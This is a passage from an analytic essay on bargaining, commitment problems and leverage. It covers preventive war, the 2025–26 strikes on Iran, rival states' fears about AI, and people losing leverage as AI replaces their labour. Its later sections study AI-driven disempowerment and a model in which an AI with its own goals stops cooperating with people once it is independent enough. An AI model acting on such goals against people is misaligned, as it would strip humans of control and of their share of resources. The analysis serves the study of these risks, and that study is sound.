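Slow negotiations can also be a problem when there is no crisis. Countries negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1980 to 1992, and it took effect in 1997. They began talks on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014 and had no binding treaty by the end of 2025. AI companies release new models every few months, so a system can fall out of use before negotiators finish writing rules for it.

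Informal norms also take time to form. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette surveyed, people needed several games to learn when cooperation would last. If a new technology kept changing the payoffs, people might never play any one game enough to know what to expect from each other.

Some treaties are quicker to agree and easier to update. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and countries agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The protocol lets them tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, without negotiating a new treaty. A treaty on AI could let a technical body update its limits in a similar way. But ozone was an easier problem, because a few companies made most of the chemicals and were developing substitutes. States may be much less willing to let others outvote them on military technology.

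### When parties can afford to wait

If speed is dangerous, the parties can agree to slow down or to communicate faster. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy. The next year, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline. It carried text instead of speech, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation. In June 1967, during Israel's war with its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. The United States used the hotline to tell Moscow that it was sending aircraft to help the ship, not to join the war.

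Hotlines and trading halts both let the parties exchange more information before anyone does something irreversible, hotlines by speeding up messages and trading halts by slowing down actions.

These arrangements can fail. One side may not answer a hotline, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Expecting a halt can also make people act faster. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if share prices fell by 5% and closed the market for the day if they fell by 7%. This gave investors a reason to sell before the market closed. It closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule.

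Much of the benefit of speed in trading comes from being faster than others. A firm that slows down alone therefore loses trades, but traders can usually tolerate a delay that applies to everyone. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim studied brief price gaps between an index future in Chicago and a matching fund in New York. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 thousandths of a second to 7, while the profit from each one barely changed. Firms were spending heavily on speed just to keep up. They propose that exchanges collect orders and process them together at fixed intervals, which would remove most of the advantage of being slightly faster.

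How much a country risks by waiting depends on what an attacker could destroy in the meantime. Suppose a warning system reports incoming missiles, and there is a 10% chance that the report is true. If retaliating against a false alarm would do 100 units of harm, launching at once has an expected harm of 90 units. Waiting an hour to check is better unless the delay would do more than 900 units of harm if the attack were real. A country with missiles hidden in submarines can wait because it could still retaliate later, but a country whose only missiles are in silos that its enemy can find might lose all of them during the wait.

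Parties can also delay only the actions that they can't undo. A hospital can let AI cut off suspicious internet traffic at once, because staff can soon restore the connection. A government can require human approval for a counterattack, which will usually still be possible an hour later.

Rivals would also need to know that the delay was real. A state could promise that its AI would wait for human approval, then remove that step from the software during a crisis without anyone noticing. Physical delays are easier to trust. If a state stores its warheads away from its missiles, it needs time to mount them, and inspectors or satellites may be able to see this happening.

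## Shifts of power between states

Suppose Rose is due to inherit the only post office in Bill's town next year. She could then charge him whatever she liked for each parcel. She promises to keep the price fair and may well mean it, but nothing will stop her from raising it once she owns the post office. Bill might prefer to contest the inheritance in court now, at great expense to both of them, rather than depend on her goodwill later. A state whose rival is growing stronger sometimes faces the same choice, between going to war now and trusting the rival's promises later.

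### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that an explanation of a war has to show why the two sides couldn't agree on a settlement beforehand. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would do each of them damage worth 0.1. War is then worth 0.4 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 0.4. Because war always does some damage, such splits nearly always exist, so it isn't enough to say that a state expected to gain from fighting or that no world government stopped it.

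The first of Fearon's two main answers is *private information*. A state knows things about its army and its willingness to fight that its rival doesn't, and it has reason to bluff or keep secrets to get better terms. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Suppose Russia put its own chances at 90%, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what was in dispute by fighting. Russia would then hold out for at least 80% and Japan for at least 40%, which adds up to more than 100%. Japan couldn't easily correct Russia's mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about their army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

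War can also result from a commitment problem, even if both sides agree on who would win. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* argues that private information can't explain every war. If misjudgement were the only obstacle to a settlement, states should come closer to one as they learn about each other. But in 1939 Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew surer of what he wanted. Some civil wars also continue for many years after each side has learned how strong the other is.

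### How a shift in power prevents a deal

Suppose two states have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another next year. The winner of a war now would take both, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. One state is declining but would still have a 90% chance of winning a war now. War is therefore worth 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7 to the declining state and 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the rising state.

To keep the peace, the rising state can give up all of this year's prize. But it can't credibly promise all of next year's, because by then it will be strong enough to fight for a share. If the declining state's chance of winning has fallen to 0.5, the rising state could expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war next year, so it won't settle for less. The declining state can therefore get at most 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 from peace, which is less than the 1.7 it can expect from fighting now.

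| Declining state's chance of winning next year | Most that peace can give it | What peace gives it if the rising state bargains hard next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The declining state prefers war if its chance of winning falls below 0.6. A fall to 0.7 leaves peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because if the rising state used all its new strength, the declining state would get a payoff of only 0.6 next year and would again do better by fighting.

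Even when the chance falls to 0.5, both states could do better with a deal than by fighting. The declining state could take all of this year's prize and 0.8 of next year's. It would get 1.8 instead of 1.7, and the rising state would get 0.2 instead of 0.1. But next year the rising state could get 0.4 by fighting, so it would have a strong reason to demand more than the 0.2 it had promised to accept. The promise wouldn't be believable even if its leaders made it sincerely. In Fearon's model, both sides fully understand each other's motives, and the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion.

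Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails in this way if the amount the rising state can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the two states save by keeping the peace. That saving is everything there is to divide minus what each side could secure by fighting now, here 2 − 1.7 − 0.1 = 0.2. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.5, the amount the rising state can secure grows from 0.1 to 0.4. This increase of 0.3 is more than the saving, so bargaining fails. If the chance falls only to 0.7, the increase is 0.1, and peace can survive.

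Peace can survive larger shifts of power when both sides would lose more by fighting. If each side lost 0.3 by fighting, the declining state would prefer war only if its chance of winning were going to fall below 0.2. With a loss of 0.4 each, it would not prefer war however far its chance fell.

Caring about the future makes peace harder to keep, because one year's concession can't make up for many years of worse terms. It had the opposite effect on Bill and Rose's swaps. Powell also analyses a version that goes on forever, in which war permanently destroys a fixed share of what there is to divide. If that share is a tenth and both states are very patient, the declining state prefers to fight once it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 11 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to make the declining state prefer fighting.

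The same reasoning applies to weapons that favour whoever strikes first. A state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike, which is also a shift in power. If war destroys a tenth of what two very patient states are fighting over, and striking first raises either side's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, they can't keep the peace. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself, since the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons until July 1914.

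Concessions can shift power too. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Powell finds that this problem is worst when a single concession abruptly changes the military odds, as handing over a mountain pass might. An agreement that required a country to shut down most of its AI chips could create the same problem.

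### Evidence from experiments and history

Laboratory experiments support the basic mechanism. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Dustin Tingley had people bargain repeatedly over money while their bargaining strength changed. Bargaining failed more often when another round was more likely, as the theory predicts. Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) likewise found that people fought more when they faced a commitment problem. Unlike the players in these games, governments have to guess the odds, and they can lose a city rather than a little money.

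Historians disagree about how often fear of decline has caused wars. A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia couldn't credibly promise to show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so their fear probably made them more willing to risk war but wasn't its only cause.

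The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and knew that the Soviets were trying to build them. This fits the theory if American leaders expected such a war to be terribly destructive. They may also have thought they had more time. In September 1949, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, though the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier.

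In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when countries targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. He regards such attacks as relatively rare, but governments have seriously considered others. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) uses data on attacks and serious plans to attack between 1941 and 2000 to study what made them more likely.

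Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack if they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation didn't seem to deter them. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of violent conflict. This rules out a simple calculation error, but doesn't test the finding on new cases.

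These findings support only part of the theory. States attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, but their decisions depend heavily on what they think the rival intends. In Fearon's model, a large enough shift in power can cause war whatever the rival's intentions. States also seemed indifferent to retaliation, which is surprising if more destructive wars are easier to avoid. One likely reason is that none of the targets had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

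### The strikes on Iran

By 2025, Iran had a *threshold capability*, meaning that it could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but hadn't done so. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that Iran became less secure between 2023 and 2025 as its nuclear capability grew. Iranian leaders concluded that showing off the programme could provoke an attack, so they quietly advanced their weapons research while trying to reduce tensions. Israel also badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences in those years, so the evidence that the growing capability made Iran less secure is only suggestive.

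On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked nuclear and military targets across Iran and killed several nuclear scientists and senior commanders, according to CSIS's *What Do the Israeli Strikes Mean for Iran's Nuclear Program?* Nine days later, the United States joined the attack and dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Iran's nuclear facilities, according to Lawfare.

Supporters of the strikes made arguments similar to Powell's. CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* argued that the opportunity might be brief because Iran would almost certainly rebuild its air defences. *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran* (Eisenstadt, 2025) argued that the attacks disrupted a dangerous situation in which Iran was stockpiling highly enriched uranium, resuming research related to nuclear weapons and greatly expanding its missile force.

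The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, beginning a much larger war. President Trump said that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme and that its missiles could soon reach the United States. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* quotes his warning about Iran getting nuclear weapons: "Just imagine how emboldened this regime would be". This is close to Fearon's point that states fear what a stronger rival would do short of attacking them.

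Many people disputed these reasons:

- The Arms Control Association, an American group that promotes arms control, found no evidence of an imminent nuclear threat and called the attack a war of choice.
- Administration officials told congressional staff that Iran's missiles and allied militias posed an imminent threat, but that they had no intelligence that Iran planned to attack American forces first, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.
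- PBS's *Fact-checking statements made by Trump to justify U.S. strikes on Iran* noted that Trump still said the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, while a White House document from November 2025 said only that they had "significantly degraded" the programme.
- Fortune (2026) collected the administration's changing explanations, one of which cited "the president's feeling, based on fact" that Iran was an imminent threat.

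The attack also drew legal objections. Finucane, a former State Department attorney, argues in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that the American letter to the UN Security Council gave no legal basis for it. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued that future risks alone don't justify self-defence. American officials cite the protection of their forces and of Israel, according to EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026).

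The lack of an imminent threat weakens the legal case for the war, but the war could still have been preventive, because a state that fights to prevent a shift in power attacks before the threat is imminent. A better reason to doubt that it was preventive is that Iran had reportedly signalled in talks that it was willing to stop stockpiling nuclear material. Al-Monitor's *Questions cloud Trump's case for war against Iran* (2026) includes this report and quotes an analyst who thought that Trump's ambitions looked more like regime change. American leaders' public statements don't make clear why they rejected the offer. They may have doubted that Iran would keep its word, which would be a commitment problem, or they may have wanted something that no nuclear deal would have given them.

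The war also shows that the gain from attacking early depends heavily on whether victory lasts. In the two-year example, winning now decided who got both prizes. If it decided only the first, war would bring the declining state 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 this year, less than the 1 it could get from peace, and it would be in the same weak position next year either way. Critics made this point about Iran from the start. Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* argued in June 2025 that bombs couldn't destroy what Iranians had learned about enriching uranium. Eight months later, the United States was attacking Iran for trying to rebuild.

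Iran's interest in a bomb seems to have grown since the strikes of June 2025. According to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said in October 2025 that he would support building one if he could return to the 1990s. In Press TV's *Nuclear deterrence* (2026), the secretary of Iran's national security council says that leaders are debating whether to keep their pre-war nuclear doctrine but have not decided. Press TV is a state broadcaster, and Iran has an interest in making its enemies regret the attack, so his statement may be partly a threat. But Iran was still refusing to let inspectors into its damaged nuclear sites in October 2026, when the International Atomic Energy Agency referred it to the Security Council, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Referred Iran's File to Security Council* (2026).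 In *The Iran War*, Schmitt (2026) judges that the United States has won nearly every military engagement but is losing the war.

### Whether states would fight over AI

Some people fear that if a country were about to build AI far more capable than humans, its rivals would have a reason to attack first. For that to happen, a lead in AI would have to bring a very large shift in power. A rival would also have to see the shift coming and believe that an attack could stop it.

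The most extreme shift would be a *decisive strategic advantage*, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as the ability to get one's way by every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it isn't at all clear that AI could provide this. A leading state would have to make nuclear retaliation against it nearly harmless, either by finding hidden submarines and mobile missiles or by shooting down almost everything they launched. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts, even if very advanced AI directed them. Other researchers think rivals would soon copy any breakthrough through spying.

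A smaller lead could still matter, but probably not enough to justify a nuclear war. In Powell's version, no shift is large enough if war would destroy half of what the two sides are dividing, and a nuclear war could easily destroy more than half.

A decisive advantage could remove this protection, because the leading state could then take what it wanted with almost no loss to itself. Suppose two states have a prize worth 1 to divide every year for a hundred years. A war now would destroy nine-tenths of each prize, and the weaker state would have only a 30% chance of winning what remained. War is then worth 100 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 to the weaker state. If its rival will be able to take everything from next year on, peace is worth at most 1, this year's prize. Even a disastrous war could therefore look better than waiting, but only to leaders who were sure of the danger and thought that winning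 would end it.

Leaders are unlikely to be sure how capable a rival's AI is. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss AI far beyond human abilities as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. Outsiders can't count AI systems as they count planes or missiles, and tests of what AI can do are often wrong. A rival could therefore miss a real breakthrough, as American intelligence missed the first Soviet atomic bomb, or react to one that hadn't happened. Patell and Guest point out that perceiving a threat may be enough to raise the risk of an attack. They cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

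This uncertainty brings back the problem of private information. Rendall and colleagues warn that both sides might expect to win because they disagree about how much AI adds to military strength. A state could also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

It is also doubtful that an attack would work. Experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme. Missiles could destroy data centres, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war over a rival's apparently harmless research. An attack might only delay the programme, as seems to have happened in Iran, and would give the rival a strong reason to use the finished technology against the attacker.

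For these reasons, a deliberate preventive war over AI seems unlikely for now. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. War could also start over Taiwan, which China already claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Fear of falling behind in AI could make both sides less willing to compromise in a crisis there, even if neither would start a war over AI alone.

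### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

If a rival might start a war because it fears what the leading state could do later, the leading state itself benefits from calming that fear. Patell and Guest study how the United States could show *restraint*, meaning a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made this easy. They identify two obstacles. Promises and penalties that matter today may mean little to a much more powerful country. Its leaders may also be replaced, or be changed by power, so even a sincere president can't vouch for a successor.

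Spending money is a poor way for a state that is gaining power to prove its good intentions. The spending is convincing only if it would be worthwhile for an honest state but not for a dishonest one. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a restrained United States, and 50 to one that secretly plans to dominate everyone once it can. The aggressive United States would be willing to match anything the restrained one would spend.

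A US promise not to dominate other countries is better backed by a penalty for breaking it. A president could promise restraint publicly and risk looking dishonest later, but American voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary if they benefited from it, and foreign governments would have little power left to punish anyone. The United States could instead place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising options, though the assets would have to be worth more than domination, and AI could make the country so rich that today's fortunes seemed trivial. Whoever held the assets would also need to be able to keep them from a country too powerful for anyone to resist.

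A *foreclosure guarantee* would go further by making domination impossible. American developers could build AI systems that lacked the necessary abilities, or that refused to use them even when the government ordered them to. If rivals were confident that this had worked, they would have no reason to fear American AI. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would have to inspect the known models and confirm that there were no secret ones. A harmless-looking model could also invent something that the armed forces could then use without the model's help.

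AI systems also help to build their successors, so each system would have to pass the guarantee on to the next. Patell and Guest warn that this could be dangerous, because developers may need to change a system's goals if they discover a mistake. Goals that nobody can remove would reassure a foreign government, but they would also prevent developers from correcting such a mistake.

No single measure is likely to be enough, so Patell and Guest recommend combining several. One modest step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how American AI models should behave. Regular diplomacy could also give rivals more recent evidence about each other's intentions, though verbal assurances are weak evidence because they are easy to give.

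Rivals are easier to reassure when they are uncertain about what will happen. Suppose a rival thinks the United States has a 20% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and, if it does, a 50% chance of using it to destroy the rival's independence. The rival then sees a 10% risk of losing its independence. If it would go to war only to avoid a risk above 8%, the United States only has to lower the rival's second estimate from 50% to below 40%, not prove that it would never abuse its power. If the rival expects to catch up in a few years, the reassurance only has to last that long.

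A leading state can also reduce the shift itself. Fearon points out that a rising state sometimes has reason to give away part of its new strength to avoid being attacked. European powers used to do something similar when one that gained territory let the others make matching gains. A country that led in AI could share some of its technology, though this would also spread dangerous abilities. Or it could develop AI more slowly, which would make each year's shift smaller and give negotiators more chances to adjust the terms. But if it slowed down alone, its rival might overtake it, and it would then need reassurance itself.

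## Groups that stop needing each other

Suppose Rose learns to dye caps. Her dye is patchy, so she would still prefer Bill's blue cap to a red one she has dyed herself, but she can now manage without him, so her disagreement point has improved. Bill's position hasn't changed, but he has less *leverage*, which is the ability to withhold something another party needs or to harm that party.

As before, a deal is worth 6 to the two of them together, and Bill gets 1 without one. If they split the gains equally, better dye has these effects:

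| What Rose gets without a deal | Gains left to share | Rose's payoff | Bill's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

When Rose can get 3 alone, Bill loses part of his share, but they still cooperate. When she can get 5 alone, they have nothing to gain from a deal, so they stop cooperating. Their combined total is still 6, but Bill has lost 2.

Cooperation can also end while both could still gain from it. If Bill's share falls to 2 and cheating would still bring him 5, Rose has to catch a third of his cheating to deter him, instead of a ninth. If he insists on the old equal split, she has no reason to deal with him, because she can get 3 alone.

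### Mass armies

Before railways, soldiers had to find most of their food where they marched, so rulers couldn't feed an army of millions for long. Rulers with money could also hire soldiers abroad. Foreigners made up about half of the Dutch Republic's army in the seventeenth century, and more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years' War.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. In 1859, France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. The share of the population in the armed forces was about 2.1 percentage points higher in war years after that date than in war years before it. This was a large increase, since the nineteenth-century average was 1.7%. After 1970, around the time cruise missiles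 became effective, the share was about 2 points lower. The French Revolution, which many scholars credit with creating the mass army, made no clear difference across the thirteen countries.

The evidence on railways is stronger than the evidence on missiles. Countries with more track had larger armies, and governments that expected a war tended to take over railways rather than build more of them, so large armies probably weren't the reason for the extra track. Onorato and colleagues have no similar evidence for missiles. The great powers have also fought few wars since 1970, and nuclear weapons gave them another reason to keep smaller armies.

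Most of these countries made conscription universal only after they had railways. Until then, richer men could often avoid service or pay a substitute. Governments now needed huge numbers of ordinary men to fight, and to fight well. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) argues that mass armies are effective only if conscripts are willing to make an effort, which gives rulers a reason to offer them the vote.

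Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, using data from 1817 onwards that include 47 occasions when countries gave the vote to men from more social classes. Conscription made such reforms more likely, but only during wars, when governments were asking conscripts to risk their lives. It didn't make countries more democratic in other ways. Aidt and Jensen (2014) found that fear of revolution led European governments to extend the vote, and found some evidence that war did too. Both explanations involve leverage over governments, since conscripts could withhold their effort and revolutionaries could do them harm.

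The need for mass armies may also have led governments to tax the rich more. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that when governments conscripted the poor, people demanded that the wealthy pay more in return. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of their later book, adds that these taxes became harder to defend as memories of the world wars faded. But Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, find that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

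The United States ended its draft in 1973, and many European countries later did the same. Men kept the vote even though their governments no longer needed them as soldiers. This suggests that rights can outlast the dependence that helped produce them, but it is only a partial test because governments still needed these men as workers and taxpayers.

### Coal and oil

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that workers gained similar leverage from coal. By 1900, industrial countries depended on coal that came from a limited number of mines and passed through a few railways and ports. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could stop a country's energy supply by striking together. Mitchell argues that they used this power to win the vote, better working conditions and the beginnings of the welfare state.

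Oil needed fewer workers than coal, and they worked above ground, where managers could watch them. Pipelines and tankers replaced most of the railwaymen, and a tanker could sail to another port if dockers went on strike. Mitchell argues that American officials encouraged western Europe to switch to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the coal unions.

British history supports only part of Mitchell's argument. The miners lost their strike in 1926, when the country ran almost entirely on coal, and won in 1972 and 1974, when oil supplied nearly half of its energy. The 1974 strike fits the argument better than oil's share of energy suggests, because oil prices had just quadrupled and coal was harder to replace. Before the strike of 1984–85, the government built up large stocks of coal. Power stations burned much more oil during the strike, and the miners gave up after a year.

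Workers in the oil industry can have leverage too. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in late 1978 stopped most of the country's exports and helped bring down the Shah. Coal didn't always empower workers, either. The historian Victor Seow describes in *Carbon Technocracy* (2021) how Japanese and then Chinese governments used the huge Fushun mine in Manchuria to build up state power while tightly controlling the miners. Workers who could cut off a fuel had leverage only where they could organise and where the government couldn't easily coerce or replace them.

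### Dockworkers and containers

Until the 1950s, gangs of dockworkers loaded ships largely by hand, one sack, crate or barrel at a time. In 1956, the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean shipped 58 containers from Newark to Houston. His company calculated that loading them cost about 16 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo on an ordinary ship.

Dockworkers on the American West Coast could see that machines would eventually replace many of them. But their union could still close every major port on the coast, and its leader, Harry Bridges, decided to sell the union's consent instead of fighting the machines. In a 1960 agreement, employers promised about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and agreed not to lay off fully registered workers. In return, the employers could bring in machines and use smaller work crews.

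The employers saved far more than they paid, so the union may have settled for too little, but it would have got much less if it had waited until the machines were in place. The agreement also did little for casual workers or for young people who would otherwise have found dock jobs later. These groups lost work too, but they had no power to stop the ships.

Shipping containers greatly reduced the number of dockworkers but didn't end their leverage. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports on the American East and Gulf coasts for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years. Each handled far more cargo than a dockworker of the 1950s, so a strike by relatively few people could do a lot of damage. A technology that replaces most of a group can therefore strengthen the members who remain, as long as they still control something others can't get elsewhere.

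### Ties that dissolve without a conflict

People can also drift apart when they stop needing each other, without anyone cheating or bargaining harder. In many Indian villages, poor households that couldn't borrow from a bank relied on loans from friends and neighbours. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues studied 75 villages in the state of Karnataka, where a microfinance company, which makes small loans to poor people, entered 43 of them. *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit Markets* (2024) reports that social networks shrank more in those villages than in the other 32.

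Ties between households that were unlikely to borrow from the company disappeared at least as often as borrowers' ties, even though borrowers would be expected to drop neighbours they no longer needed. The households unlikely to borrow also lost the most informal borrowing and found it hardest to keep up their spending when their income fell. The researchers found a similar pattern of lost ties in Hyderabad, where a lender had chosen at random which neighbourhoods to enter first, so differences between the neighbourhoods can't easily explain the pattern.

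Their explanation is that people form and keep many ties through chance meetings. Suppose a villager usually meets eight people in the square each evening. If four of them get loans and stop coming, the villager may decide the walk is no longer worth it, and the remaining four have even less reason to come. Better detection of cheating wouldn't help, because nobody has cheated.

Something similar may have happened to hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games from the finished programs. This used to take teams of volunteers years, so they needed one another's help. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to do much of the work. On 15 October, the site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media. People who only wanted the code were better off, but those who had enjoyed working together lost something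 that the code couldn't replace. The closure of one site is only an anecdote, but a count of finished projects would have shown only the progress and missed this loss.

### Citizens whose work nobody needs

Workers who lost leverage in one industry could usually find another employer, because the economy as a whole still needed people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could end that need, even if no AI system plotted against anyone. Firms would replace people with AI because it was cheaper and better, and firms that refused would lose business to those that switched. Governments would face similar pressure from rival states.

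People influence governments and markets deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have even more influence simply because governments and firms can't function without them. A government needs workers to tax, officials to apply its laws, and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Firms need employees, who spend their wages as customers. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the American economy for more than a century, which helps explain why so much of what the economy produces is for ordinary people.

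The paper distinguishes *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay comfortable but have less and less say, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment resembles Bill's smaller share, except that the economy may grow enough to make people richer even as their share shrinks. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy.

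Governments could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this obvious remedy would solve one problem but worsen another, because citizens would depend on the government for food and rent when it no longer needed their taxes.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this with the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that gets its money from oil has little financial reason to build schools, and the same would be true of one that got its money from AI. Drago and Laine argue that parents' preference for human teachers, which some people expect to protect teachers' jobs, won't help if nobody with money has a reason to fund the schools.

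But oil states differ enormously. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who faced a serious threat of revolt, such as Oman's, built welfare states to survive. That threat gave Oman's people leverage even though their ruler didn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and armed drones to greatly weaken this kind of leverage.

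Norway, which was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, did better still. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Democracies that lead in AI would start from a position more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's. However, the Norwegian government gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil. It still needs taxpayers, and people to staff its army and courts. No country has yet shown that good institutions can survive when the government needs none of these people.

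*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people gradually lost power. People who saw their jobs disappearing might instead strike or elect governments that restricted AI while they still had the leverage. The West Coast dockworkers acted in time, but they had one union and could easily see what the machines would do.

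### How much independence is too much

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a simple model to work out when trade alone would keep people at least as well off as they were before AI. The model treats people as one party and the AI systems in use as another that acts as if it had its own goals. People get a share x of the resources, and the AI gets the remaining 1 − x.

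Let θ (theta) be the AI's *independence*, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without people's cooperation. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at θ = 1 people add nothing. Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all. If it takes everything and works alone, it produces θ. If it cooperates, it works at full productivity with what is left after people get their share, x, so it produces 1 − x. It therefore gains from cooperating only if x is less than 1 − θ.

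Let x_h be the share people need to be as well off as before AI. It is less than 1 because AI also makes resources more productive in human hands. Let x̄ be the share that keeps human labour and institutions going, without which people can't supply what the AI needs. A deal that benefits both sides has to give people more than x_h and at least x̄, so it exists only if

**θ < 1 − max(x_h, x̄)**

In Mohseni's main example, x_h is one-third and x̄ is 0.05, so exchange can work until θ reaches two-thirds. At θ = 0.5, giving people any share between one-third and one-half leaves both sides better off. At θ = 0.8, the AI would give people at most 0.2, less than the one-third they need. How much the AI can produce doesn't matter in itself, because doubling its output with people's help also doubles what it could produce alone, so θ stays the same.

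Some economists think people will always have something to sell because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose a computer running an AI model can earn $600 an hour doing research, and can do an hour of Bill's bookkeeping in one minute. The computer could earn $10 from research in that minute, so an employer would do better to hire Bill for anything less than $10 an hour. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that well-paid work could survive this way as long as computing power is limited.

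The argument shows that Bill's work has some value, but not that he can live on what it pays. If new data centres reduced the value of an hour's computing to $60, the employer would pay him at most $1. Smith notes an exception to the argument. If energy can be turned into more computing, firms might outbid people for the energy they need to live. In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage means that θ is below 1, but people need θ to be below 1 − x_h.

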